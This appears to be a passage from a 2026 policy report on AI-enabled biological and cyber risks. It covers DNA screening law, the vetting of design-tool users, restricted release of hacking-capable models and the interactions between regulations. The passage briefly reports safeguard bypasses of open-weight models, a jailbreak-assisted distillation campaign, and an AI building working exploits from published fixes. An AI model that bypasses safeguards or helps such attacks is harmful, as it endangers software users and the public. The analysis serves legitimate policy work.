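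The largest gap is that the rules cover only federally funded research. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The small group in the biological example would have none either, so it could legally buy from an uncertified supplier that serves only private customers. Such a supplier has little reason to pay for screening. Suppliers that serve both markets may find it simpler to screen everyone. IFP spoke to a German company that adopted a premium screening tool because customers wanted to qualify for US grants, which is some evidence for this effect.

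Certification may also make evasion easier. Federally funded scientists need to know which suppliers they may use, but if the list of certified suppliers is public, an attacker can look for one that isn't on it. IFP warned against publishing such lists. Requiring every supplier to screen orders would largely remove the problem, because an attacker could no longer assume that an unlisted supplier doesn't screen.

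Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would extend screening beyond federal grantees. The Senate bill, which Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026, would also require suppliers to support a privacy-preserving way to detect split orders. PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* puts the Senate bill's maximum penalties at $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations. The Counterfactual's *AI Can Already Evade DNA Synthesis Screening* (2026) criticises the bill for not addressing AI-redesigned sequences. NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills and have NIST test screening software against AI-redesigned sequences. Neither bill had passed by mid-November. Any bill still pending when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

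The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that the proposal would cover every business selling or making synthetic DNA in the EU, with audits by member states and penalties of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue. They expect adoption in 2027. Britain has voluntary guidance, and a New Zealand bill has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. China has no national rule, though major suppliers such as BGI belong to an industry group whose members commit to screening.

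Mehta and Hopkins warn that regulation could entrench large suppliers. Free screening tools and a public NIST standard reduce this risk. The remaining cost, mainly staff time for difficult orders, is probably still a greater burden for a small company.

### The AI companies' letter to Congress

In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and Meta's chief AI officer, signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory for nucleic acid synthesis. The Foundation for American Innovation, which helped to organise the letter, published it as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories call the evidence about present-day risk from AI "genuinely mixed" but think AI may erode the knowledge barriers that have kept people from obtaining biological weapons. They wanted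 Congress to act in that session.

The letter contains no demands on AI companies. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), reporting on it for Fortune, observed that the executives were seeking protection from a threat their own technology had helped to create. A critic could add that if DNA suppliers carry the legal duty, AI companies look responsible without taking on any burden themselves, and lawmakers may feel less pressure to regulate the models.

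The signatories reply that the case for screening is decades older than current AI and doesn't depend on any view of AI. The names on the list support this. They include Sayash Kapoor, a prominent sceptic of claims about AI's capabilities, and the heads of the DNA manufacturers Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, whose companies would bear the cost. Manufacturers that already screen have a commercial reason to sign, though, because a mandate would impose the same costs on competitors that don't.

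Screening DNA orders is more than a diversion from regulating AI developers, but it doesn't justify leaving them without duties. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups wrote to Senate leaders in September that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety", and asked for binding government standards and independent audits. *Cotton, Klobuchar Intro Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* (Rocco) reports that the same organisation had endorsed the Cotton–Klobuchar screening bill. These positions are consistent, and a sensible package would include both screening and duties for developers. Screening does nothing about an attacker who already has a live pathogen, so developers' own biological filters and vetting still matter.

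### Know Your Scientist

A DNA supplier typically deals with a customer only after the design is finished. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes a three-tier scheme that would start checks earlier, when someone asks to use an AI tool that designs proteins or genomes. The paper argues that nobody can yet reliably predict whether a new protein is dangerous, so the company hosting the tool should give more weight to who is using it.

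In the first, scientists apply through their university, hospital or company instead of directly to the host. The institution confirms the applicant's identity, role and purpose. The host decides which institutions to trust and sets stricter conditions for more dangerous tools. Independent researchers need an institution to sponsor them.

The second tier screens what the tool produces. The system flags output that resembles a viral protein, and a reviewer checks whether it fits the user's stated purpose. Such output fits the work of a scientist developing a flu vaccine. If the user had said they were studying mitochondria, the reviewer would ask why they generated it and could freeze the output in the meantime.

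The third tier covers behaviour over time. A user might keep drifting away from the declared project without ever generating a clearly alarming design. Once enough signals accumulate, a person reviews the account and decides whether to suspend it.

The main penalty is loss of access, both for individuals who misuse the tools and for institutions that repeatedly vouch for people who do. Feldman and colleagues want hosts to share a list of those they have excluded, so that a banned user can't move to another host. Hosts could adopt these measures through their terms of service without waiting for new laws.

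Like other forms of vetting, the scheme would help more against the small group than against a state institute. It doesn't cover tools that people run on their own machines. Stewart cites an assessment by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience that put 13 biological tools in its highest risk category, eight of them open-source. When someone downloads such a tool, the DNA supplier is again the first firm that can refuse to serve them.

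The host's knowledge could still help the supplier. An IFP proposal describes a credential that scientists would earn once and present to both AI platforms and DNA suppliers. This would save honest scientists repeated checks and could reveal suspicious activity across several companies. But someone who stole a credential could use it everywhere, so suppliers should still check the sequence of every order, even from trusted customers.

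### Ranking biosecurity actions by feasibility and impact

Governments can't fund every proposal at once. Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use*, collected proposals from earlier reports, placed each at the step of making a biological weapon where it would act, and judged how feasible and how effective it was likely to be. They gave priority to seven strategies, containing twelve separate measures:

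| Strategy | Who would mainly act |
|---|---|
| Removing dangerous knowledge from models (five measures) | AI developers |
| Filtering what goes into and comes out of biological design tools | Tool developers and hosts |
| Using AI agents for biosecurity | Developers, suppliers and governments |
| Paying people who report safety flaws | AI developers |
| Enforcing existing protections on materials and equipment | Governments, sellers and laboratories |
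| Better detection of outbreaks and tracing of attacks | Health and security agencies |
| Checking metadata and audit logs before making DNA | DNA suppliers, with records from tool hosts |

The second column is an interpretation, since several strategies need more than one kind of firm. In the last strategy, for example, a supplier could check a record of how a customer produced a design only if the design tool kept one.

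Much of the list concerns the models and design tools themselves, which balances the case for measures on DNA suppliers. The list also includes enforcing existing rules, which may be quicker than developing new technology. Dettman and colleagues ranked the measures by projected rather than measured effects, so the list is better for deciding what to develop first than for estimating how much risk each measure removes.

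### Apps that make sexual deepfakes

Firms outside AI can also help prevent harms unrelated to biology. Software makers can reduce network attacks by fixing flaws before attackers find them. Other firms can limit sexual deepfakes by refusing to help "nudify" services reach customers or collect payment. These services turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. Many of them can use open-weight image models, so model developers have little power over them.

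Nudify websites rely on a small number of large companies. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, examined 85 of these sites in 2025. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and 54 let visitors sign in with a Google account. These companies could have disrupted most of the sites by withdrawing their services.

App stores have often acted only after outsiders complained. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, reported that Google's store had 55 apps that could digitally undress people in photos and Apple's had 47, although both companies had rules against such apps. Apple then removed 28 of them, and Google suspended several. Developers can easily mislead reviewers, as the dating-app studio did by hiding features during review, so a store needs to test apps again after approving them.

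Withdrawing a service can have a larger effect. MrDeepFakes, then the best-known website for sexual deepfakes, closed in May 2025. Its operators said that a critical service provider, which they did not name, had cut them off permanently and that they had lost data.

In May 2025, pressure from payment processors led Civitai, a website where people share image models, to ban models made to imitate real people. The news site 404 Media later found that users had copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. The ban made the models harder to find and removed a source of income for their makers, but the models remained in circulation.

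None of these cases includes a count of victims before and after, so they can't show how much abuse the firms prevented. The method works differently here than for DNA because anyone can copy an image model in minutes and an operator can republish a banned app under another name, whereas a customer refused by a DNA supplier still has no DNA. Payment companies may have the most lasting effect on commercial services, because a seller needs a verified business and a bank account to take card payments, and these take longer to replace than an app. Payment companies can't stop someone who runs a free model at home. For that person's victims, social media platforms matter more because they can stop the images from spreading.

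## Timing restricted release so that defenders can prepare

The AI models that are best at finding software flaws are also good at exploiting them. If a developer releases such a model to everyone at once, attackers and defenders get access at the same time. The developer can instead give it first to the people who maintain important software, let them repair the flaws they find, and release it more widely later.

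That head start lasts only while attackers cannot get the same ability elsewhere. Lead time is the period between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide, uncontrolled availability. It usually ends when a developer publishes an open-weight model that can do the same work, because nobody can withdraw that model afterwards. Holding a model back therefore postpones misuse, and it reduces harm only to the extent that defenders use the delay to repair weaknesses.

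### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Researchers usually estimate the lag by testing an open-weight model, finding the hosted model that scores about the same, and counting the months between the two release dates. AISI and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both did this in 2026, as did the research group Epoch AI and Lyptus Research. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the group's results, and The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes the Lyptus study.

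| Who measured | Ability | Lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | Hacking, short tasks | 4 months (GLM-5.2) | 70 tasks, five attempts at each |
| AISI, July | Hacking, long attacks | Nearly 7 months (GLM-5.2) | Mainly a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, ten runs |
| CAISI, July | Hacking | 4 months (GLM-5.2) | Match with Claude Opus 4.6 |
| CAISI, July | Overall | 6 months (GLM-5.2) | Match with GPT-5.2 |
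| Lyptus Research | Hacking | 5.7 months (open models generally) | 291 tasks, rated by how long a person needs for them |
| Epoch AI, October | Hacking | 6–7 months (GLM-5.3) | Cyber version of its capabilities index |
| Epoch AI, May | Overall | 4 months (average since January) | General capabilities index |

AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so by its tests the gap has narrowed. It gives less weight to the long attacks because it has few simulated networks to test on. It also made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly shorter.

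Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier can depend as much on the test as on the model. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier overall, while AISI found that on short hacking tasks it matched a hosted model five months older. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train on public tests, deliberately or not, which would make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

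An average lag also doesn't show how long one particular ability will stay scarce. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many rivals would match its Mythos Preview model within six to twelve months. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. That puts the release at about 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

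Whether the lead time ended that day depends on what counts as matching Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, write for Anthropic that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived", because GLM-5.3 can also build complete attacks on its own. Epoch AI's index puts GLM-5.3 level with the frontier of about January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Both could be right, since an index averages many abilities and an attacker may need only one. For planning against network attacks, five months is a reasonable estimate of the lead time and four months is a cautious one. Distillation may shorten it further. The hacking figures do not apply to biology, as AISI notes of its own results.

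### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. Its launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

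Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (2026) states that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Mozilla is the clearest example of a defender using the head start. Its report *The zero-days are numbered* states that its team fixed 22 security bugs in one Firefox release with the help of Claude Opus 4.6, and 271 in a later release with an early version of Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications.

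Repairs have gone much more slowly in the open-source software that Anthropic scans itself. By 22 May the company had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. Anthropic said the number was low because many reports were only weeks old, it was probably unaware of some fixes, and maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly.

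Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on a dashboard, which stood as follows on 2 November. They cover flaws of every severity.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about one in eight reported flaws, so the recency of the reports alone cannot explain the low count in May. Anthropic has not given a comparable count for the partners' own software. Repairs there may have gone better because companies can fix their own code without waiting for volunteers.

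Bruce Schneier, a security expert, complained in June that almost none of the flaws had a fix and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic says that details of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. In May it had published a ledger of coded entries, which outsiders can use to check the details when it reveals them.

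In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that the totals in that ledger did not agree. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity works for a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, but the maintainers have no such interest and know their software best. The headline figures for serious flaws are therefore probably too high. Even half as many serious flaws would have been more than defenders could repair.

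### The government's role from June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
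3. A developer that takes part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early to strengthen critical infrastructure.

Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using this process to require licences for new models. Microsoft has since proposed mandatory testing before release. The order also tells agencies to form a clearinghouse to coordinate finding flaws and distributing fixes, and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools.

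The length of the government's access was negotiated. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and that some in the industry wanted 14. The length matters because rivals keep working while the government tests. Mythos Preview's lead lasted 143 days, so 30 days is about a fifth of that lead and 90 days is nearly two-thirds.

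Ten days after signing the order, the government used a compulsory power instead. Anthropic had just released Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and Fable 5, a public version of the same model with more safeguards. *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) reports that on 12 June the government issued an export control directive suspending access to both models for all foreign nationals. Anthropic shut them off for everyone to make sure it complied. The government cited national security. Anthropic believes the disputed bypass of Fable 5's safeguards prompted the directive.

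On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to about 20 customers the administration had approved. The same day, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of network defenders and infrastructure companies, while Fable 5 stayed offline, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Restoring Mythos 5, the less restricted model, first makes sense if the aim is to help selected defenders before anyone else, but it left out every security team that relied on Fable 5, the public version.

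In July, sources told CNBC that the partner lists for both Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, now needed government approval. The White House called participation voluntary, but the sources disagreed (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). Access widened again in the following months as Fable 5 returned, OpenAI opened Daybreak to individuals, and, on 6 October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into its larger Cyber Verification Program.

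### Whether a fix can arrive in time

A head start protects a system only if three things happen before it ends: somebody finds the flaw, somebody repairs it, and the system's owner installs the repair. The time to spare is:

*days to spare = lead time − (days to find and check + days to repair + days to install)*

The table uses the 143 days between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. Anthropic reports that a serious flaw takes two weeks on average to repair. By convention, people who find a flaw keep it secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a fix appears so that users have time to install it. The other figures are illustrative assumptions.

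| System | Find and check | Repair | Install | Total | Days to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser that updates itself weekly | 30 | 14 | 7 | 51 | 92 |
| Open-source program, average repair | 30 | 14 | 45 | 89 | 54 |
| Open-source program, repair takes the full 90 days | 30 | 90 | 45 | 165 | −22 |
| Hospital that installs updates twice a year | 30 | 14 | up to 182 | up to 226 | as low as −83 |

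If the government keeps the model for 30 days first, the open-source program with an average repair time has 24 days to spare instead of 54. Under the 90-day draft, it would have missed the deadline by 36 days.

The table follows a single flaw, but maintainers have thousands to deal with. When Garrity wrote in September, Anthropic's totals were 26,153 findings and 421 fixes. By 2 November they had risen by 11,813 findings and 208 fixes, or about 57 new findings for each fix. Not every finding needs a fix, and most never reach a maintainer because people have to check them first. But at that rate, a longer lead time would mostly add to the list of unfixed findings. More money and staff for repairs would probably protect more systems than another month of restricted access.

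### Attacks built from published fixes

Fixing a flaw can also increase the risk to anyone who has not yet installed the fix. Open-source projects often publish a fix in their code before they ship it to users, and an attacker who reads the fix can work out what the flaw was. Security researchers call the time between publishing the fix and shipping it the patch gap.

Epoch AI tested how well an attacker could use an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, to exploit the gap (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). The model received only the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. For all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, it built a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking anything. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and no provider's safeguards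 intervened. The fastest took 12 hours, within a limit of 48.

The experiment was harder than it appears from those figures. The team spent more than $100,000 in total, including the cost of a realistic test environment. Attacks on the latest versions of Firefox also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after the team spent about the same amount. Still, a criminal group could copy the method for much less than it cost to develop, and Firefox's weekly updates are too slow to counter an attack that takes two days.

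Closed-source software is also vulnerable to attacks built from security updates. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview used 21 security updates to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, to build eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Epoch AI has not tested open-weight models on this task.

Software makers can shorten the gap by keeping a fix private until they are ready to ship it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says the company normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who update late. Keeping the reports private helps less if a model can find the flaw from the fix alone.

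### Systems that remain exposed

The head start did most for large companies that own their code, employ security staff and can send updates directly to users. Several kinds of systems got much less from it:

- **Open-source programs with few maintainers.** Many larger products contain them, so one unrepaired flaw can affect companies that have never heard of the program.
- **Organisations that install updates slowly.** A hospital may have to test an update before it can risk interrupting patient care. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports the comparison that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.
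- **Old equipment.** If the manufacturer has stopped issuing updates, no amount of lead time will produce a fix.
- **Organisations outside the programmes.** Glasswing grew to about 200 members, but Anthropic itself expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools.

For these systems, the most useful preparations are measures that work without a fix for each flaw. Anthropic recommends requiring a second proof of identity at login, setting systems up securely from the start and keeping complete logs. None of these measures is new or requires access to a restricted model. An organisation with little money should probably take them before it applies for early access.

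### Disputes over the restrictions

The government's argument starts from what the models can do. In a summary, the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) warns that they can find unknown flaws, write working attacks and carry out complex operations with little human help. Anthropic had given much the same reasons for withholding Mythos Preview. A government can also know which targets foreign intelligence services are pursuing, which a developer mostly cannot. This is a fair reason to give the government a say in who gets early access.

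Critics of the June ban accept that the models are powerful but deny that the ban made anyone safer. In an open letter two days later, 54 security professionals argued that other available models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7, could also find flaws, and that taking the best tools from defenders was dangerous while adversaries were advancing. Some of them work for companies that use or sell such tools, so they had an interest in opposing the ban. Even so, the public evidence supports them. Anthropic said the bypass had exposed only minor flaws, and the directive, though aimed at foreigners, also cut off American defenders. The case for the ban would be stronger if the government had unpublished evidence of a more serious bypass.

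OpenAI went along with the approved-customer release but said that government-controlled access should not become "the long-term default". It described the arrangement as a temporary step towards wider release within weeks. OpenAI earns more from a wide release, but Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, also objected. She complained that officials were choosing customers company by company without a law or oversight. A company that the government turns down may have no way to find out why or to appeal.

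The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the narrower criticism that Executive Order 14409 sets no public criteria for trusted partners, so outsiders can't judge whether the government chose them well. The NSA's director helps set the standard for covered models and also decides which models meet it, with no outside check for mistakes. The article proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI developers for money, assess the models. It also proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for trusted partners based on what they do. The government would still make the final decision.

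Publishing the criteria seems worthwhile. One criterion could be, for example, that a partner maintains software that many hospitals use, which would reveal nothing about the classified benchmark. An extra assessor is harder to justify if it adds weeks, because defenders would lose those weeks of lead time. The research centres could avoid much of the delay by testing during the government's 30 days.

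Another objection is that the dispute should be about open-weight models. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand no longer believe anyone can keep these abilities from attackers. The White House framework reportedly did not cover open-weight models as of August. Z.ai chose to give selected security partners GLM-5.3 two weeks early, but an average repair takes about that long to develop, which leaves no time to install it. After the weights were released, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attempts.

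Mozilla and others repaired real flaws in the months before GLM-5.3 appeared, so calling the restrictions "moot" goes too far. But if the restrictions had lasted much longer, their benefits would not have justified the harm to defenders, because once attackers have an equivalent model, withholding the restricted one from an honest security team only weakens that team.

### Adapting as restrictions lose force

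Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues made a general version of this argument two years earlier in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They distinguish measures that change what AI systems can do or who can use them from adaptation, which reduces the harm from a given capability once it has spread. They argue that restrictions become less effective because the cost of building a model with a given ability keeps falling. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for about a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3 used. A government that tried to restrict models that capable would have to oversee more and more small developers, and eventually perhaps individuals.

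Their paper sorts adaptation by the point at which it acts. Applied to the criminal group that steals data, the categories look like this:

| Kind of adaptation | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Makes the attack harder to attempt or less attractive | Keep staff contact details private; prosecute offenders |
| Defence | Makes an attempted attack less likely to succeed | Repair flaws; limit how many employees can open sensitive files |
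| Remedy | Reduces the damage after a successful attack | Keep backup systems; compensate victims |

With Glasswing, Anthropic combined the two approaches by restricting the model to speed up defence. The project has done little for remedy, meaning limiting the harm after an attack succeeds, which matters most for systems that will not get a fix in time. For example, a hospital that can run on paper for two days and restore its records from a separate copy will suffer less from an attack, whichever model the attackers used.

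Bernardi and colleagues note that limits on the most advanced models at any given time may stay practical after limits on a fixed level of ability have failed, and they don't propose giving up restrictions. This suits a rolling policy, in which each new model goes to defenders first and restrictions on older models end as equivalent models appear.

The argument applies less well to the small group that wants to make a pathogen. Society can adapt to that threat through DNA screening, outbreak detection and stocks of vaccines and masks, but these defences take longer to put in place than a software update and cannot undo a release. The new US screening rules take about eleven months to come fully into force, which is longer than any of the lags measured for open-weight models. A developer that holds back a biological capability should therefore decide in advance which defences must be working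 before it widens access, rather than only setting a date.

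## Checking how the measures affect one another

A developer can hold back its strongest model for months, but defenders gain less time if rivals catch up by training on outputs from the models it does sell. The developer's account checks determine how easily rivals can do this, and a shortage of chips gives them more reason to try. Someone who chooses each measure separately will miss links like these.

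Environmental regulators have faced the same problem for decades. In *Designing Smart Regulation*, condensed from the last chapter of their 1998 book with Peter Grabosky, Gunningham and Sinclair argue that a combination of instruments usually works better than any single one, but that using every available instrument ("smorgasbordism") overloads firms, wastes public money and can pair measures that work against each other. Some pairs always help each other, some always interfere with each other, and for many the result depends on the circumstances. In *Smart regulation* (2017), they complain that governments liked the idea but mostly picked a "grab bag" of tools without checking how they fitted together.

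In legal scholarship, Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) describes parties, such as accountants and lawyers, who don't commit the main wrong but can disrupt it by refusing to cooperate. Model developers, cloud companies and DNA suppliers are in a similar position. Real business deals involve several gatekeepers who depend on one another, and splitting the work among them leaves gaps. Tuch's *Multiple Gatekeepers* points out that earlier theory had pictured one gatekeeper, or several who could each stop a fraud alone.

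### Filling in the grid

A designer can do the check in a spreadsheet, listing the measures down the side and again across the top. Each cell then asks what the row measure does to the column measure. Direction matters because an effect can run one way. Four measures give 12 questions and ten give 90, though many cells will stay empty. Five answers cover most of the rest:

| Relation | Meaning | Real example |
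|---|---|---|
| Enables | The first measure supplies something the second needs in order to work | Once the US government made companies disclose their toxic releases, investors could take pollution into account in share prices |
| Reinforces | Each works alone, and together they achieve more | The US 33/50 programme encouraged firms to cut toxic releases voluntarily, while existing law still bound firms that didn't join |
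| Duplicates | Both stop the same attempts, so the second adds cost but little protection | A cloud company's identity check on a large AI customer repeats much of what the customer's bank has already done |
| Displaces | The first sends misusers to a route the second doesn't cover | After OpenAI blocked a hacker's requests, the hacker ran autonomous attacks on DeepSeek's model |
| Undermines | The first makes the second work less well | Australia's tax subsidies for diesel weakened its voluntary agreements with industry to cut greenhouse gases |

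The environmental examples come from Gunningham and Sinclair. The diesel subsidy wasn't part of Australia's climate policy, so a designer who listed only climate measures would have missed it. The grid should therefore have rows for existing laws, contracts and subsidies that affect the package. A check that seems to duplicate another may still be worth keeping, because two checks that catch the same amateurs may miss different professionals.

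Below is part of a grid for the criminal group that steals data. The entries are judgements, and another designer might reasonably change some of them. The last row is there because some business customers insist that a developer keep none of their data.

| Effect of the row on the column | Chip limits | Developers' account checks | Monitoring across requests | Early access for defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
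| **Chip limits** | – | Undermine: false accounts become more valuable | None | Reinforce: rivals may take longer to catch up |
| **Developers' account checks** | Reinforce: copying a model gets harder | – | Enable: the developer can link requests to one customer | Enable: the developer can tell who is a defender |
| **Monitoring across requests** | Reinforce: it can reveal copying | Reinforce: it can reveal stolen accounts that passed the check | – | Reinforce: it can reveal a partner's misuse |
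| **Early access for defenders** | None | Undermine: approved accounts become worth stealing | Undermine: permitted attack work looks like misuse | – |
| **No-retention contracts** | None | None | Undermine: there is no history to search | Reinforce: firms with secrets are readier to join |

For each bad entry, the designer can change one of the measures, add a third that repairs the damage, drop one, or keep one in reserve. Australia, for example, let industry phase out a group of ozone-depleting chemicals voluntarily, backed by a law that would automatically impose tradeable quotas if industry missed its targets. Gunningham and Sinclair like this approach except where the harm could be catastrophic or irreversible, in which case they would start several measures at once. A government could therefore try lighter measures first against data theft, but it should start model safeguards and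 DNA screening together against a pandemic pathogen.

### Chip limits and copied models

Developers routinely use distillation, training one model on another's outputs, to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is over companies that use false accounts to distill a competitor's hosted model, against the competitor's terms.

A company that is short of chips has more to gain from copying a stronger model, because using that model's worked answers saves it computing and research. Chip limits can therefore give companies more reason to try to get past developers' account checks. If those checks fail, the copying partly offsets the chip limits.

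In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said they had been targets of such copying, according to Lawfare. Google described one attack of 100,000 queries to Gemini, and Anthropic's figures are much larger. The first row below comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the second from Lawfare's account of a letter Anthropic sent to US lawmakers, and the third from ThePrint.

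| Period | Accused | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts | Exchanges per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported in February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | More than 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 in total |
| 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Operators affiliated with Alibaba | 28.8 million | More than 25,000 | About 1,150 in total, or 26 a day |
| May to July 2026 | Operators linked to Alibaba | More than 151 million | More than 3,500 | Up to about 850 on the busiest day |

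The two Alibaba counts overlap in time, so adding them could count some exchanges twice. The last column shows why checking accounts one by one is not enough. A programmer could easily send Claude 26 requests in a day, so an AI developer would have to notice that thousands of accounts were behaving alike.

The US government responded on 23 April with a memo from Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. In it, he accused actors based mostly in China of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract abilities from American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). ASIS International reports that the White House planned to share information with AI companies and help them coordinate. Anthropic says the campaign that began the day before the memo continued for six weeks after it.

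A stronger response came in September 2026, when the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint US advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. It describes companies that buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers. The companies also reach American models through cloud platforms, resellers that hide users' details, and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". When a model's developer blocks one route, the companies' software automatically switches to another.

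Two of the accusations are directly relevant to other measures in a package. The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Copying could recover some of the time that Moonshot reportedly expects to lose if it can't use Nvidia chips overseas, so the estimate of a three-month delay looks even more likely to be too high. The agencies also say that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens (word fragments) of GPT-5.5 data by mid-2026. Z.ai's GLM models largely determine how long defenders have before attackers can get a similar hacking tool. It is unclear how much time the copying saved Z.ai.

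Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. This is plausible, since a company copying a model's programming skill has no particular reason to copy its refusals.

The accusers have an interest in the matter, since American developers lose business to cheaper rivals and their government wants to stay ahead of China. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who notes that distillation is common across the industry and calls the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". That is a fair point about the technique, but it doesn't address the alleged false accounts. The advisory's list of models that DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3 is also not reliable in every detail. It includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in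 August 2025, months after R1 appeared, though the entry may refer to later versions of DeepSeek's models.

This evidence does not prove that chip limits caused the copying. The agencies trace the campaigns to late 2024, two years before the US remote-access rule, although earlier export limits may have contributed. A better test will come after 17 February 2027, when existing data centres need licences under that rule. If copying rises sharply among the companies that lose access to chips, the case that chip limits push companies towards copying will be much stronger.

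Compute rules are unlikely to catch the copying itself. Suppose a company collects 150 million answers of 2,000 tokens each, or 300 billion tokens in all, and trains a model with 30 billion parameters on them. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token:

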